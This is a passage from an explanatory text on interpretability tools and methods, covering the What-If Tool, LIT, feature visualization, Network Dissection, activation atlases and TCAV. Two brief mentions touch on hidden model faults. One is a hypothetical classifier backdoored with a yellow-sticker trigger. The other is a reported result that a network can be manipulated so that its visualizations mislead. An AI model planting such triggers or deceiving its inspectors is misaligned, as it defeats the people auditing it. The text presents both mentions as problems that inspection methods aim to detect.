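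Partial dependence plots can mislead in other ways. By default, the tool tries ten equally spaced values between the smallest and largest in the data. If the largest is 100,000, these values are about 11,000 apart, and the plot could miss the dip near 3,411. Users can enter a narrower range, but they have to suspect that there is something to find. Some edited records may also describe implausible people, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate, and the model's scores for them may mean little. Counterfactual examples avoid that problem because they are real records, but they usually differ from the selected record in several fields, so the two methods are most useful together.

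The tool can also average the plots for all records in the dataset. Like the group averages in ActiVis, this average can hide differences between records. Wexler and colleagues suggest comparing it with the plots for single records.

### Why the designers kept the model closed

The team spent 15 months developing the What-If Tool and testing it with users. At their company, they recruited four teams and eight individuals who were already building models and monitoring them in TensorBoard. The researchers first checked that a simple prototype worked with each participant's model and data. They then asked participants to think aloud while exploring the model, let them use the prototype in their daily work for two to three weeks, and interviewed them. After releasing the tool, they held a workshop with five beginners who brought their own data, and a public one at Harvard University that more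 than 70 people attended.

The studies changed who the tool was for. The team had hoped to reach data journalists, activists and civil society groups. But using the tool requires a trained model and a dataset, so the designers settled on people with some machine learning experience, such as computer science students, data scientists and product managers.

The studies also led the team to change the design, in one case by making it less interactive. At first, moving a classification threshold immediately rearranged the dots in the display. Visual analytics usually aims for this kind of close linking, but users found the constant movement confusing. The team replaced the dots in that part of the tool with simpler summaries of correct and incorrect predictions, which users liked much better.

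Wexler and colleagues give several reasons for building a black-box tool. Developers cannot always access a model's internals. A tool that needs only inputs and outputs works with almost any kind of model, and its explanations take the same form for all of them. Citing earlier work by Marco Ribeiro and others, they also argue that some models are too complex to interpret meaningfully from the inside.

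Their own studies gave them a more practical reason. They write that showing a model's internals "would be useful" for testing hypotheses, but would have required users to write code for each model, which users generally liked less. The people in the internal study were working on their own models, so lack of access was probably not the obstacle. Their preference is good evidence that they found this approach less convenient, but it doesn't show that the internals would have been uninformative. The researchers list using internal information, where available, as a natural next step.

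The What-If Tool soon relaxed its black-box rule somewhat. According to PAIR's *What-If Tool releases*, version 1.5 could display an attribution for each field if the model supplied one, and version 1.7 could search for counterfactual examples with similar attributions instead of similar field values. Some ways of calculating attributions need the model's gradients, so developers who used them had to provide more access to the model.

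### What users found with the What-If Tool

The best evidence for the tool is a bug it exposed in a working system. A machine-learning researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 test records and a model already in use, edited single records, and then looked at the partial dependence plots. The line for one field was completely flat in every record, although the researcher had expected the field to matter a great deal. The researcher searched the code and found a bug that had for some time kept the field from reaching the model when it made real predictions.

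An analysis of the network's weights could easily have missed this bug. It arose when the model was used, not when it was trained, so the trained weights may well have given the field a strong influence. Someone who studied only those weights would have correctly concluded that the field mattered to the network, but it did not matter in the system as a whole. Testing the whole system from outside has an advantage in such cases.

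In a second case, an engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a health measurement from an earlier one. A display of the predictions raised suspicion because the first version's were almost always higher. The engineer plotted that version's training data and found that the later measurement was almost always larger than the earlier one. A search through the code helped show that a bug had swapped the two, so the model, in the engineer's words, "was just solving a different problem." Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the bug because the same faulty code had prepared the test data.

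The third case is harder to interpret. Students at MIT studied the Boston police's stop-and-frisk practice using a public dataset of more than 150,000 encounters from 2011 to 2015. They trained a linear classifier to predict whether officers had searched or frisked the person, and examined it as a stand-in for the department's decisions. For many encounters, the nearest counterfactual example differed only in the officer and the date and time. The students concluded that the officer's identity was the most important input, ahead of age, gender and race.

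The counterfactual examples show that changing the officer could reverse the classifier's prediction, but they are weaker evidence that the officer mattered more than race. If the tool treated officers as categories, its search barely penalised a mismatch between two of several hundred officers and penalised a mismatch in race or gender much more. It would then have favoured examples that differed only in the officer, even if changing the person's race would also have reversed the prediction. The students also concentrated on encounters with scores close to 0.5, where a small change is enough to reverse the prediction. A fairer comparison would change each field in turn for all the encounters and count how often the prediction reverses. The officer could also have stood in for something else, such as the neighbourhood where that officer usually worked, if the other inputs did not fully capture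 it.

The students also used the tool to compare groups. It splits the data by one or two fields, such as sex and race, and reports the accuracy and types of error for each group. It can also search for a separate threshold for each group to satisfy a chosen definition of fairness. In the census example, demographic parity requires the model to give positive predictions to similar shares of men and women, so the tool raises the threshold for men and lowers it for women.

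The What-If Tool calculates what each definition of fairness requires, but it does not determine which one to use. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022) note that researchers have proposed more than twenty measures of fairness and agree little on which to use. They review the What-If Tool as one of five interfaces for investigating fairness, and observe that most research of this kind serves data scientists rather than subject experts or the people affected by decisions. They therefore worked with six loan officers and six data scientists at an Italian bank to design their own interface. Their review describes the What-If Tool's functions but does not measure whether its users reach correct conclusions.

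### How LIT adds internal views

Language models fit less easily into a tool built around tables, because a sentence has no fixed set of fields and a model may return a label, a translation or a list of word spans. Google Research's *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)* (2020) presents LIT as a successor to the What-If Tool that draws on its lessons but handles a wide range of language tasks. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) add in *The Language Interpretability Tool* that switching between tools or adapting code from a research paper could take days.

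LIT has developers declare what kind of data their model accepts and returns. For example, a model might judge whether a hypothesis, such as "An animal is outdoors", follows from a premise, such as "A dog is running on the beach". The dataset's developer declares the premise and the hypothesis as text and the correct answer as a label that can be "follows", "contradicts" or "neither". The model's developer declares that the model needs both texts and returns a probability for each label.

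Each LIT component then uses the types it supports. The accuracy component uses probabilities over labels. If the model returns 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the component takes the highest, uses the declared list to translate its position into "follows", and compares this with the correct answer. This calculation does not depend on the input's subject, whether the input consists of sentences, or the software used to build the model.

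Internal views work in the same way. If the model also returns embeddings, the lists of activations that represent each sentence, the developer declares them and LIT adds a three-dimensional map that places similar sentences close together. If the model returns attention weights, LIT draws them for every layer and every attention head, the components that compute the weights. With gradients, LIT can calculate a saliency map over the words. If the model returns only probabilities, LIT can still make a saliency map with LIME, which removes words at random, runs the model on the altered sentences and estimates each word's influence from how the output changes.

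This design reduces the work that had kept model internals out of the What-If Tool. A developer still has to write code for each model, but only once, after which all the suitable displays become available. It also lets one program serve as both a black-box tool and a viewer for model internals.

### What LIT found in three models

Tenney and colleagues support their design with three worked examples. In the first, they test whether BERT, a language model from Google, handles negation when it classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They search a standard set of review sentences for the word "not" and find 56, all of which the model classifies correctly.

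A perfect score on 56 sentences is not conclusive. Even if the sentences were a random sample, a model that failed on one in twenty such sentences would still get all 56 right about 6 percent of the time. The model might also have learned only that "not" usually occurs in negative reviews. The researchers therefore look at one sentence, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", which the model correctly rates as negative. The saliency maps suggest that "not" and "ultimate" matter most. When the researchers delete "not", the prediction becomes strongly positive. When they restore it and replace "ultimate" with "worst", the prediction becomes mildly positive.

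The second edit is more informative because a model that treated "not" as a sign of a bad review would have rated "not the worst" as negative. The result counts against that explanation for this sentence, though establishing a general rule would take many more such pairs. The parts of LIT also worked well together, with the saliency map suggesting which words to change and the edits testing whether those words mattered.

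In the second example, the researchers look for gender bias in a model that works out what a pronoun refers to. They use Winogender, a set of test sentences that each contain a pronoun, an occupation and another person. A sentence might read "The technician told the customer that she had finished the repair". The correct answer is the technician, whatever the pronoun. The researchers select occupations in which fewer than 25 percent of workers are women. When the pronoun refers to the worker, the model is right for 83 percent of the male pronouns and 37.5 percent of the female ones.

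The 45.5-point gap is strong evidence that the model's answers depend on gender where they should not, at least on these sentences. LIT made the gap easy to find because the researchers could filter the sentences, split the results by pronoun and read the accuracy for each group. These accuracies are not enough to tell where the bias comes from. The training text may mention male technicians more often, or the model may have learned the association from a few sentences and applied it widely.

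The third example does try to find a cause. A model that summarizes news articles produced the faulty phrase "replaces as captain by former captain". Tenney and colleagues loosely followed a debugging procedure that Hendrik Strobelt (the lead designer of LSTMVis) and others published in 2018. They used the model's embeddings to retrieve 25 similar examples from its training data. In those examples, "captain" appeared 34 times, "former" 16 times, and "replaced by" three times. The researchers take this to suggest that the training data predisposed the model to the phrase.

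That may be right, but the article was about a cricket captain, so similar examples would probably contain many of the same words even if they had nothing to do with the error. Retraining the model without these examples and checking whether the phrase still appears would give better evidence. Here LIT uses the model's internals to find relevant data quickly, but the explanation remains a hypothesis.

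Tenney and colleagues state several limits of LIT. It examines finished models and is not directly useful for monitoring training. In 2020 it could handle about 10,000 examples at once, far fewer than tools without an interactive display. Because LIT is not tied to any particular machine-learning software, methods that need to manipulate parts of a model directly, such as integrated gradients, require extra code. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients at many steps between an empty input and the real one, so it has to feed the model a series of altered representations. Switching off a unit inside a network also requires extra code.

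### Later versions and maintenance

LIT gradually took over the What-If Tool's functions. *New features and new data modalities in LIT* (Wexler, 2021) announced that version 0.4 supported tables and images, partial dependence plots, fairness thresholds and counterfactual examples for tabular data. The version also added TCAV, PAIR's method for measuring how much a human concept influences a model. In December 2022, the team changed the L in the name from "Language" to "Learning" to reflect the wider scope (Wang, 2022, *Learning Interpretability Tool*). According to PAIR's *Releases*, the renamed version could handle up to 100,000 examples.

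Version 1.1 adapted LIT to models that generate text. It shows how strongly each earlier part of a text influenced the words the model produced. Users can measure this for word fragments, words, sentences or paragraphs, so a developer can see which sentence of a long prompt most affected an answer. Version 1.3 made it easier to run these displays on Google's cloud service with models such as Gemini, Gemma, Llama and Mistral.

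PAIR no longer actively maintains the What-If Tool. The last version of its TensorBoard plugin, 1.8.1, dates from January 2022, according to its entry in PyPI, the Python package index (*tensorboard-plugin-wit*, 2022). TensorBoard's 2.13 release notes describe the plugin as "unsupported" and direct users to LIT. The code is still public, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded its last change in September 2024.

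LIT's position in 2026 is better but not entirely clear. Its latest release, Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024), is dated 20 December 2024, and PyPI's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* still lists no newer one. The project's GitHub repository showed an update in December 2025, so the project continued after that release. PAIR's introductory page, *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, describes it as "under active development by a small team", but Tenney and colleagues used the same words in 2020, so the phrase is weak evidence about the present.

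User evidence for LIT also comes mainly from its makers. In July 2022 PAIR invited LIT's users to take part in a study to improve the tool, according to the project's mailing list, *lit-annoucements*. Such a study can show which functions people need and where they get stuck. A different kind of study, one with a planted fault, could test whether LIT helps people understand models correctly.

### Which questions need the mechanism

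The What-If Tool cannot show what happens inside a network, but unlike LSTMVis and ActiVis, it lets users edit an input and rerun the model. These edits therefore show that an output depends on an input, not just that the two are correlated.

Changing an input is enough to answer some questions. A bank can find out whether its model would have approved the same application from a man by changing the gender field and rerunning the model. If the decision changes, the field has an influence, and studying the weights could not make that more certain. An unchanged decision is less conclusive, because the field may matter for other applicants or at other values. The researcher with the flat plots had good reason to suspect a fault, but confirming it took a search through the code.

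This kind of testing is limited by the number of possible inputs. A record with only 20 yes-or-no fields has 1,048,576 possible versions, and a model could respond to a combination that nobody tries. Suppose someone trained the skin classifier to call a mark harmless whenever a small yellow sticker appears in the photograph. The doctor could test hundreds of ordinary photographs, with and without rulers, and never discover this. An engineer who examined the classifier's units might notice one that responds to yellow stickers, but only if she could recognize what it responds to.

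Input tests can also separate rival explanations, once someone has thought of them. Adding a dark hair to a photograph would help show whether the skin classifier reacts to rulers or to any thin straight line. The engineer got that idea by looking inside the network, but someone without access to the internals could test it by changing a photograph.

Repairing a model often requires more than testing it with changed inputs. The developers of the pronoun model could retrain it on sentences that balance male and female technicians and measure whether the 45.5-point gap had closed. They could not tell from the Winogender results whether the model had lost the association with gender or had only learned to avoid it in sentences of this type. Testing other kinds of sentence would help. If the developers also knew which components carried the association from the word "technician" to the choice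 of pronoun, they could check whether retraining had altered those components and choose new test sentences accordingly.

LIT could support part of such an investigation because it can compare two models on the same data. A developer could load the pronoun model twice, once unchanged and once with one attention head switched off, and see whether the gap narrows. The developer would have to write the code that switches off the head, and would first need a reason to suspect that head rather than the hundred or more others in a model of this kind.

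## Pictures of what a unit responds to

An engineer who suspects a hidden fault in the skin classifier can record every activation inside it, but she gets only numbers. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a post announcing new work at Google Brain, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) give "neuron 538 fired a little bit" as a typical finding and add that it doesn't help even experts much. They wanted findings such as "the floppy ear detector fired", which require someone to work out what neuron 538 responds to and then tell other people. That person can name the neuron or show a picture, which may be a photograph that activates the neuron strongly or an image that a computer generates for the purpose.

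Pictures of what a unit responds to seemed useful for both explainable AI and circuits research. A doctor can look at one without knowing what a weight is, and a researcher can use the same picture to label a unit in a diagram of connections.

### Photographs and synthetic images

The simplest method is to run many photographs through the network and display the ones that activate the unit most. Researchers call these dataset examples, and CNNVis put patches of them into its clusters. Dataset examples can be ambiguous. The photographs that most activate the classifier's ruler channel would show both rulers and worrying marks, because doctors placed the rulers beside those marks. The engineer could not tell from the photographs which of the two the channel detects.

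Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, a Distill article, give this as the main reason for generating an image instead. Their method is training in reverse: it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of a single picture, starting from random noise, until the chosen unit responds strongly. The goal is the image x that gives the highest value of

a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. For a channel, a(x) combines the activations at all positions. The same procedure works for a whole layer or for the score of an output class.

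Without the penalty, the procedure works as follows on the edge detector with weights −1, 0 and 1 and a constant of −0.2. If the three pixels start at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the activation is 0.1. The gradient is −1 for the left pixel, 0 for the middle one and 1 for the right one, so the procedure darkens the left pixel and brightens the right one. After a step of 0.1 the activation is 0.3, and when the outer pixels reach black and white it is 0.8. The result is a picture of an edge, but the middle pixel still has its random starting value, and a viewer can't tell from the picture that this pixel has no effect on the activation.

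Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report that without a penalty, the method fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns when applied to real networks. The unit responds strongly to these patterns, although nothing like them occurs in real photographs. The researchers do not fully understand why the patterns form, but they suspect layers that skip positions, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradients.

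Researchers therefore constrain the image, a step known as regularization, so a feature visualization always reflects both the unit and its maker's idea of what an image should look like. Each method has a drawback. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels removes noise but also removes real edges. For the edge detector, if R is the sum of these differences, the sharpest possible edge scores 0.8 − λ and a plain grey picture scores 0, so the grey picture scores higher once λ exceeds 0.8. A gentler method shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Some researchers instead train a second network to keep the image realistic. This gives the most lifelike pictures, but a viewer can't tell which details came from the unit and which from the second network.

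### Network Dissection: scoring units against labels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) starts from the objection that someone still has to interpret the pictures, and it automates the naming of what each unit responds to. The MIT team assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. They tested every unit against 1,197 of these concepts.

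For a unit k, the method records the activation at every position of every image and finds the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions. It then enlarges each activation map to the size of the image and keeps the region above the threshold, Mₖ(x). If L_c(x) is the region that carries the label c, the score is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

with both sums running over the images. This is the intersection over union, the area that the two regions share divided by the area that they cover together. Suppose a unit's regions cover 2,000 pixels in total, the lamps cover 3,000, and 400 pixels belong to both. The score is 400 / 4,600, or about 0.087. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04, so this one would be a lamp detector.

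The threshold is low enough that two regions of equal size pass it if they share just under 8 percent of their area, so a "lamp detector" may have more than 90 percent of its strongest activations outside lamps. It is low because a unit's region covers only 0.5 percent of positions. If sky covers 5 percent of them, even a perfect sky detector could score no more than about 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

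Crowd workers checked the labels by looking at the 15 image regions that most activated each unit of a scene classifier and judging whether a phrase described most of them. In the highest convolutional layer, they accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of descriptions that people had written. In the lowest layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent, because Broden has few words for simple patterns. These percentages cover only units that people had already managed to describe, which were 194 of 256 in the highest layer.

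Bau and colleagues tested whether single units deserve this attention by applying a random rotation to all 256 units of a layer, which replaces the units with mixtures of them. For example, if unit a responds to lamps and unit b to sky, a rotation can replace them with u = (a − b)/√2 and v = (a + b)/√2. No information is lost, because a later layer can recover a as (u + v)/√2. But v responds equally to lamps and sky, so it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. After the random rotation, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, so the network's own units match human concepts far more often than arbitrary mixtures do. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had a similar impression from their pictures, although they found that random mixtures often looked meaningful too.

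Some changes that improve a network also make it harder to interpret. Batch normalization, which the expert using CNNVis had used to fix his network, raised the scene classifier's accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 percent but seemed to reduce the number of detectors considerably.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a longer version of this work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), through its explainable AI (XAI) programme. The programme's aim was to explain AI systems to their users, but its funding of this analysis of single units doesn't by itself show that any user received a better explanation.

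### The Building Blocks of Interpretability

By 2018 researchers had several ways of interpreting a unit, but almost no software for using them together. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the Distill article behind the Google post, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) attribute this to a division of labour. Machine-learning researchers had developed powerful methods, including feature visualization and attribution, but studied each in isolation and neglected how to display the results. Researchers in human-computer interaction had begun to build rich interfaces for neural networks but had not engaged deeply with these methods.

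Hohman and colleagues made the same complaint about machine-learning researchers. The criticism of the interface builders fits ActiVis, which displays activations without a picture of what each neuron detects. It is less fair to CNNVis, which shows image patches. The article cites both LSTMVis and ActiVis, so its writers knew the visual analytics work and set out to add what they thought it lacked.

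"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" examines the activations in one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 1,000 output classes. The activations for one image form a cube, with two dimensions for position and one for channel. For example, a layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels would have 100,352 activations for a single photograph. A semantic dictionary makes part of this cube readable. It sorts the strongest activations by size and replaces each channel's number with its feature visualization. The reader might see pictures of a floppy ear and a snout instead of "channel 12" and "channel 305".

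The dictionary shows which detectors are active but not whether they matter for the result. For that, the researchers multiply each activation by a gradient:

attribution = a × ∂y/∂a

Here y is the score of a class, a is the activation, and ∂y/∂a is the gradient. In this invented example, the network has to choose between "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat".

| Detector | Activation | Gradient, Labrador | Attribution, Labrador | Gradient, tiger cat | Attribution, tiger cat |
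|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Striped fur | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Grass | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Grass has the strongest activation but does nothing to separate the two classes. Most of the separation comes from the floppy ear. Summing the attributions of all channels at each position shows where in the picture the evidence lies, and summing each channel's attributions over all positions shows which detectors supplied it. A saliency map gives only a version of the location information, for one class at a time and for pixels, which mean little by themselves.

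The same formula works between two hidden layers if y is the activation of a later unit. A user can click on a channel and see which earlier channels contributed most to it and which later channels it supports. This is the part of the article closest to mechanistic interpretability. Researchers later studied such connections through the weights in the Circuits thread.

A display with hundreds of channels overwhelms its reader, so Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues also reduced their number. They flattened the cube into a table V, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximated it by the product of two smaller tables:

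V ≈ W × H

H describes a few groups of channels that tend to be active together, and W records how strongly each group is active at each position. Neither table contains negative numbers, so groups can only add to one another. The researchers found that this gave more meaningful groups. With six groups, the two tables describe the invented layer with 6 × (196 + 512) = 4,248 numbers instead of 100,352. The user might see one group for the dog's ears and another for the background, each with its own picture and region of the photograph.

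The reduction always loses information, and its designer decides what to keep. The designer can choose groups that reproduce the activations as closely as possible, or groups that reproduce the attributions. The second choice favours whatever influenced the result. Each photograph needs its own groups, so they can't be collected into a permanent list of the network's features, the kind of list researchers later tried to build with sparse autoencoders.

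### Doubts about the interfaces

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues call their interfaces speculative and discuss in a closing section whether people should trust them. One concern is that a semantic dictionary relies on a unit meaning roughly the same thing in every image and on its picture showing that meaning. They had found many GoogLeNet neurons for which this seemed true, but also "poly-semantic" ones that respond to a mixture such as cats and cars. They had chosen GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, so their examples are a poor guide to other networks.

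Their other doubt concerns attribution, which treats the network as if each activation contributed separately. Suppose a score of 6 is the product of an ear activation of 2 and a snout activation of 3. Multiplying each activation by its gradient, which is 3 for the ear and 2 for the snout, gives both an attribution of 6, so the attributions add up to twice the score. Switching off the ear first removes all 6 points, and switching off the snout afterwards changes nothing. In the opposite order, all 6 points are attributed to the snout. The researchers considered this a minor problem between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is nearly linear. For layers further apart, they relied on their experience that attributions from high-level features to the output were fairly consistent.

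They also said an interface should not mislead users about the model, and acknowledged that their own displays could improve in this respect. The article does not measure how often users are misled. Much like the visual analytics papers, it relies on demonstrations, and the team helped others repeat them by releasing its code as a library called Lucid.

### An atlas of one classifier

A semantic dictionary covers one photograph at a time. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) wanted an overview of everything a layer represents. They ran a million photographs through GoogLeNet, which they call InceptionV1, and recorded the activations of all channels at one random position in each. They used the program UMAP to place these lists of activations on a plane, with similar lists close together. Then they laid a grid over the plane, averaged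 the lists in each cell, and generated an image for every average. In the resulting map of a middle layer, animal heads shade into fur and legs, then into the ground beneath them, then into beaches and water.

Each cell also has a label for the class it most supports, according to the same attribution formula. To study one class, the researchers faded out the cells that contribute little to it. For "fireboat", the remaining cells in a middle layer showed windows, cranes and water. The windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly, so the network seemed to tell the two apart partly by the presence of water or buildings.

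Comparing similar classes revealed stranger associations. One cell that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" looked like a shark's teeth and pink mouth but also supported "baseball", apparently because of the red stitching on the ball. To test this connection, the researchers pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network changed its answer to "great white shark". When they enlarged the ball, the answer became "baseball". Adding noodles could similarly change the answer from "frying pan" to "wok", although less reliably. Air tanks seemed to help the network recognize scuba divers through detectors it also used for steam locomotives.

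The team then tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 training photographs of the class in question. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about 40% of the photographs, and in about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They also tested a patch of random noise to check that the other patches did more than cover up the original object.

This test is the best evidence in the early Distill articles that pictures of a network's internals can teach people something true. Someone using a black-box tool would have had no reason to try pasting a baseball into a photograph of a whale. The test doesn't show whether the shared detector causes the error. To find out, the researchers would have had to suppress the detector and paste in the baseball again. They also say that many comparisons between classes reveal no such patch and that they chose their examples by hand.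 The rate of two in five therefore applies only to patches that already looked promising.

An atlas depends on choices that its reader may not notice, such as the grid and the layout program. Averaging can hide a feature that occurs in only part of a cell. Two atlases of slightly different models are hard to compare because similar features end up in different places.

### Meanings without words

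The best argument for showing what a unit responds to, instead of naming it, is that some units have no suitable name. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues mention the shimmering column of sunlight on rippling water, which people recognize but English has no ordinary word for. GoogLeNet also has several floppy-ear detectors that seem to respond to different ear lengths, degrees of droop and surroundings. A single name for all of them would lose those differences.

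Network Dissection can't handle such units. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that detects a recognizable concept scores badly if Broden lacks it, so the method would miss the yellow stickers in the skin photographs. Newer methods that automatically match images to words have a similar weakness. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) notes that they depend on a fixed vocabulary and struggle with subtle concepts.

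A picture doesn't depend on a vocabulary of labels, but viewers have to interpret it themselves. In one scene classifier, people described a unit as detecting horizontal lines, while Network Dissection labelled it "crosswalk". Both descriptions fit the images, but only the first implies that the unit would respond to a horizontally striped shirt. Another limitation, according to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), is that looking at the most strongly activating images works only for features that respond to a particular spot in the image.

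### When the pictures disagree

The two kinds of picture sometimes lead to different interpretations. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a GoogLeNet channel, number 143 in the layer mixed4a, whose synthetic image shows eyes and downward curves. From this image, the channel looks like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several images at once, with a term in the objective that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The images had only a furry texture in common. The photographs were also consistent with a response to texture, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

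In this case the single synthetic image was too specific, as the photographs showed. The extra images are not fully reliable either, because making them differ from one another can add irrelevant details, such as eyes. The images generated for another channel, number 55 in mixed4e, showed cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. No single picture could represent that channel, and the researchers took such cases as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong thing to interpret.

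### Testing the pictures on people

If a picture conveys what a unit responds to, a person who has seen it should be able to predict the unit's behaviour on a new image. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to test this for units in the middle of a network. Participants saw reference images for a GoogLeNet channel, either synthetic images made by the Distill method or photographs, and chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel strongly. They were right 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with photographs. Without reference images, they were right close to 50 percent of the time, as expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

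The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 confirmed the result. The second experiment also showed no significant difference between laypeople and people who knew such networks, which is encouraging for showing these pictures to doctors. Participants did not do significantly better on channels that looked easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones, so selective examples in publications may be a smaller problem than critics feared.

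The task was fairly easy, because one of the two new photographs activated the channel as strongly as possible and the other as weakly as possible. It may also have favoured photographs over synthetic images, since participants had to match photographs with photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is reasonable for a doctor, but an engineer may care more about rare inputs that the collection doesn't contain. Synthetic images might be more helpful for those inputs, and this test could not have detected that.

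Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the claim that synthetic images isolate causes. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two versions of it, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered in a different place. Participants judged which version would activate the channel more. If synthetic images separate a dog's eye from the rest of its face, they should help participants choose correctly more than photographs do. Each of the 323 crowd workers saw only one kind of reference image.

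Workers were right 68 percent of the time with synthetic images, 66 to 67 percent with photographs and other alternatives, and 60 percent with no reference images. Even the best images raised accuracy by only about 8 percentage points. The differences between the kinds of image were not significant, so the study did not show the supposed advantage of synthetic images.

These experiments covered one network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the original task with 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 answers. Participants were more accurate with photographs than with synthetic images in every network where the researchers tested both. With photographs, they were right about 80 percent of the time, but accuracy fell sharply when the two photographs in a question activated the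 unit to less extreme degrees. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet's 6.8 million weights to 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the network Distill had studied.

### Why a perfect picture can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for the reason inside the network. They used the output units of GoogLeNet because each is known to stand for one class. A good synthetic image of a cat should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as a photograph of a cat does. They measured this similarity in every layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores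 rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. This claim is a little stronger than the measurement supports, since an image could show what a unit responds to most while differing from photographs in many other respects. People in the earlier experiments also predicted better with synthetic images than without any. But the result does cast doubt on using a synthetic image to trace how a photograph leads to an output, as a circuits researcher would want to do. The team also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that the visualizations become misleading while its accuracy hardly changes.

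Their mathematical argument applies even if nobody has manipulated the network and the pictures are perfect. Suppose two units in the skin classifier both have their highest activation, 1.0, for rulers and their lowest, 0, for bare skin. For dark hairs, one has an activation of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The pictures that activate the two units most and least are the same, so an engineer who has only these pictures can't tell which unit responds to hairs almost as strongly as to rulers. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, the two extremes do not guarantee a correct prediction even of whether a new image's activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest.

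They recommend feature visualization for exploring a network but not for confirming what a unit does, and advise combining it with photographs and other methods. For the ruler channel, the engineer would treat the picture as a guess, collect photographs of hairs, pen marks and rulers, including many that activate the channel only moderately, and check whether the guess predicts the activations.

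## Human concepts as directions inside a model

An engineer can start with a unit and use pictures to work out what it means, or she can start with a concept and look for it in the network. If she suspects that the skin classifier relies on rulers, she can run photographs of rulers through it and look for what their activations have in common. The network may represent rulers across many units, none of which looks like a ruler detector by itself, so she searches for a combination of units. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, two of PAIR's founders, helped develop this concept-first approach, first on image classifiers at Google and later at Harvard on a network that predicts board game moves and on a chatbot.

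### From example photographs to a direction

In a layer with only two units, every photograph produces two activations, which the engineer can plot as a point on paper. If the ruler photographs lie mostly towards the upper right and other photographs towards the lower left, she can draw a straight line between the two groups. A concept direction is an arrow at right angles to this line, pointing towards the ruler photographs. Real layers work the same way but have many more units, so the line becomes a flat boundary and the arrow becomes a list with one number for each activation.

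Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call such an arrow a concept activation vector. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), uses it to measure how a human concept affects a prediction. For "striped" and "zebra", it works as follows:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
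3. Train a linear classifier, which separates the two sets with a flat boundary. The direction at right angles to the boundary, scaled to length 1, is v.
4. For every zebra photograph, calculate how the zebra score changes when the activations move slightly in the direction v.
5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the score rises.

The calculation in step 4 is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the list of activations that photograph x produces at the layer, and h turns those activations into the class score. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the score changes with each activation. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If K photographs belong to the class, the result is

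TCAV score = (number of photographs with S(x) > 0) / K

The attribution formula in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" multiplies the same gradient by the activations, while TCAV multiplies it by a direction the user chose, so its result describes the effect of the user's concept.

In this invented example, the engineer tests the concept "ruler" on four photographs from the "cancerous" class, at a layer with two units. The linear classifier has produced the vector v = (0.6, 0.8).

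| Photograph | Gradient of the "cancerous" score | S(x) | Counts towards the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
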